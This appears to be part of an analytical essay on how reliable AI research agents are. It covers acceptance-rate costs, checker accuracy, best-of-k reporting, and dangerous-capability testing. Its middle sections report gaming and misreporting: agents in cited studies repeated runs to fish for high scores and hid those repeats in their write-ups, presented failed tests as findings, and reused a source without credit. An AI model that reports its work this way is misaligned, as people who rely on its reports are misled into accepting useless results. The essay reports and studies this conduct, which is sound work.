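Someone has to pay for the failures and for the work of finding them. If each attempt has the same chance of passing the check, the average number of attempts needed for one acceptance is 1 divided by that chance. So:

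cost per accepted result = (cost of one run + cost of checking it) / acceptance rate

With a run that costs $10, the formula gives:

| Cost of checking one result | Half of results accepted | One in ten accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $1, for an automatic test | $22 | $110 |
| $50, for an engineer's time | $120 | $600 |

An agent that passes one time in ten, with an automatic test checking its work, is slightly cheaper than one that passes half the time but needs an engineer to check its work. When people do the checking, their time soon costs more than running the agent, so raising pass@1 saves more money than making runs cheaper.

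An average acceptance rate can make the expected number of attempts look too low. If the agent passes 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the rest, the average is 50%, which suggests two attempts per task. The true average is 5.6, because each hard task takes about ten attempts. The agent would keep trying forever on a task it can never do, so the user should set a maximum number of attempts beforehand and give the task to a person when the agent reaches it.

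### Accepted results that are bad

Some accepted results will be bad, and their share depends on the agent as well as the checker. Take an agent whose runs are good 6.7% of the time, the success rate in ResearchGym, and a checker that accepts 95% of good runs and 10% of bad ones. In 1,000 runs:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |
| Accepted runs | 64 | 93 | 157 |

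Only 64 of the 157 accepted runs (41%) are good. The checker is right about 90% of the time, but bad runs are so common that the 10% of them it accepts outnumber the good runs. If half of the agent's runs were good, the same checker would accept 475 good runs and 50 bad ones, so 90% of accepted results would be good.

The cost formula also needs a correction here. If a run costs $10 and a check costs $1, each accepted result costs $70, but each good result costs $173.

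For 90% of the weaker agent's accepted results to be good, the checker could accept no more than about 0.8% of bad runs. Adding a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of good results from 41% to 87%, but only if the two checks' errors are independent. Two language models that read the same persuasive write-up may both accept a bad run.

### How agents describe their own results

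Persuasive write-ups of weak results are a problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could match a recent training technique they had never seen. In this technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

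GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human invention's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents then repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up.

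The agents repeated runs and reported the highest score, a practice called best-of-k reporting, but obscured k, the number of runs. A reader who trusted the write-ups would have accepted useless methods, so Owen and Bye had to check each claim against the logs. Anyone who delegates such work should allow time to read the experiments as well as the report.

Newer models had probably seen the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither fully matched the original, which again suggests that carrying out an idea is hard even for an agent that knows it. The study covers a single invention, so it can't show how often agents would succeed with others.

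### An open question and no score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) went further than Owen and Bye by giving the agent no score to improve. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data expects. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors to produce a paper. The original authors then graded it as they would a conference submission.

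They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was the weak point. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on data they had invented or picked by hand. They then presented the failed tests as findings. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

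Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their experiments. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave the recommendation too much weight.

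Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers the reviewing agent rejected were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. For the earlier calculation, the study gives some evidence of how often the reviewer accepts bad work but none of how often it accepts good work.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant manipulation of results. Their agents abandoned attractive claims that the evidence went against. This may be because the agents had no single score to raise, but the studies also used different models and only a few runs.

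Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including two pilots. One run repeated a question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology also acknowledges that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could influence the work. However, both papers scored too low for a modest bias to explain their rejection.

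A research group can use the division between engineering and judgement to assign work. A person can choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, and review the first experiments before the agent drops an idea. The agent can run the experiments, which are easier to check one at a time than a finished paper.

### Which tasks OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents finish real research tasks for its own staff. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI covers tasks that its researchers chose to delegate, and EconoTimes gives these figures for success without human help:

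| Task | Success rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | August 1 to October 18 |

These are pass@1 figures, which suit work that a researcher will review. They do not show whether an agent that failed a task would succeed on a second attempt. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise since March. The Rundown AI noted that the success-rate charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes.

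A task with a lower success rate can be safer to delegate if its failures are easier to detect. When an agent monitoring a training run misses a problem, it may leave no sign of the mistake, and the run can waste expensive computing time until someone notices. Code for serving a model can usually be tested by checking that its output matches that of the existing code. With a good set of tests, a 25% success rate can be acceptable for this code, while 79% may be too low for monitoring training runs unless a person or another program also checks them.

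The success rates do not include time spent reviewing the agents' work. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. Researchers it interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic's "led" means doing most of a task under human supervision, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.

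### Whether consistency will catch up

If agents soon become consistent, users can skip many of these precautions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give evidence that this is happening slowly. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency*: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
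- *Robustness*: it still works when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and it is more confident when it is right.
- *Safety*: its failures do limited harm.

One measure of outcome consistency takes each task's success rate p over five runs and averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds in exactly half of its runs. With only five runs, chance pushes the measure up, so an agent whose true success rate is 50% on every task would score 0.2 on average. Like the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1, the measure is only useful alongside the average success rate.

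The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 questions for general assistants and 26 customer-service tasks. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general questions. Recent models' estimates of their chances of success were closer, on average, to their actual success rates. On the general questions, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is what a reviewer with limited time needs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

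Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a good average.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model good enough to solve every task would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that agents are far from perfect and that people keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. The gap between best results and consistency may therefore close on any given task but reappear on the next, harder one. Their results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and neither benchmark is in machine-learning engineering. In that field, ScienceFlow already wins nearly the same number of medals in every pass.

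Progress on a fixed task can be quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that leading models now win more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty, whereas six months earlier leading models had struggled to beat it. A game has clear rules and a clear result, so it is easier to practise than research is.

### Giving agents more labour

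Joel Becker, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argues that many tests understate what agents can do because they let them do too little work. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Becker (2026) says an agent has done enough work only when more spending no longer improves its result, or when it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

His main example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The agents' best score kept rising as they were given more attempts, although he and his colleagues had expected results to level off quickly. He also points to WeirdML, where a task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but costs a few dollars at most with an agent. On PostTrainBench, some agents stop after two to four hours of the ten they are allowed, although longer runs tend to do better.

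Becker's argument is mainly about the best result from repeated runs. A single attempt at RE-Bench levels off with time, but a harness can make several independent attempts in sequence and submit the one with the highest score. This works because the agent can usually see its score on these tasks. The user receives only one result, so the system looks like a single, more dependable agent. The extra attempts can turn a high pass@k into a high pass@1, but only if the score used to choose between them is reliable.

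The chip-design logs give Becker's view some support. Shi and colleagues found that the median run stopped after 19% of its allowed time, and that on each of the five tasks the best run stopped later than the worst. The extra time may have improved the results, or agents that were making progress may have had more reason to continue. Kirgis and colleagues' study is evidence against Becker's view. Their agents left most of the model budget unspent despite encouragement to use it, and a 24-hour extension did not fix either paper. When an agent cannot measure its progress, more labour helps less, and the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues describe is hardest to remove.

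### Tests for dangerous capabilities

People who test models for dangerous capabilities have good reason to look at a model's best result across runs, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times and needs only one success. An ability that appears in 1% of runs matters to that person, even though it is too unreliable for ordinary work.

Small tests can easily miss such an ability. Fifteen test runs would all fail 86% of the time, while someone who made 300 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. A test meant to rule out a danger therefore needs many runs, generous budgets and a good harness. Becker argues that agents get too little labour. If so, the measured best case will be lower than the real one.

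In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it assesses capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound on what the model can do. It runs safety evaluations, such as those for forbidden content, at the lowest reasoning setting that customers use, because that setting represents most usage.

Laboratories report many of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI reported the share of MLE-bench competitions in which the model won at least a bronze medal, both in a single attempt and in at least one of n attempts. In a separate chart of success rates on agentic tasks, it tested the model before and after adding safety measures and plotted the higher pass rate. Counting the best of n attempts and plotting the higher rate are both reasonable ways to estimate an upper bound, but a customer who used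 either result as a forecast would expect too much.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three models in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though it places all three at that level for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. On an internal benchmark of self-improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

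The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol further trained the smaller Luna model after a brief prompt, choosing the training settings and processors and running the script. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this. A single success matters to a safety assessment because it shows that the model can do the work. But without the number of attempts and the amount of human help, readers can't estimate how often the model would succeed.

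Outside testers also have trouble measuring these abilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs. R&D World reports that discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures robust, but still concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post that presented this conclusion.

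An interval that wide gives little help in deciding what to delegate, and its upper end is too high to rule out many tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A research group can still test an agent on the group's own work by running a few representative tasks several times and counting how many results its reviewers accept.
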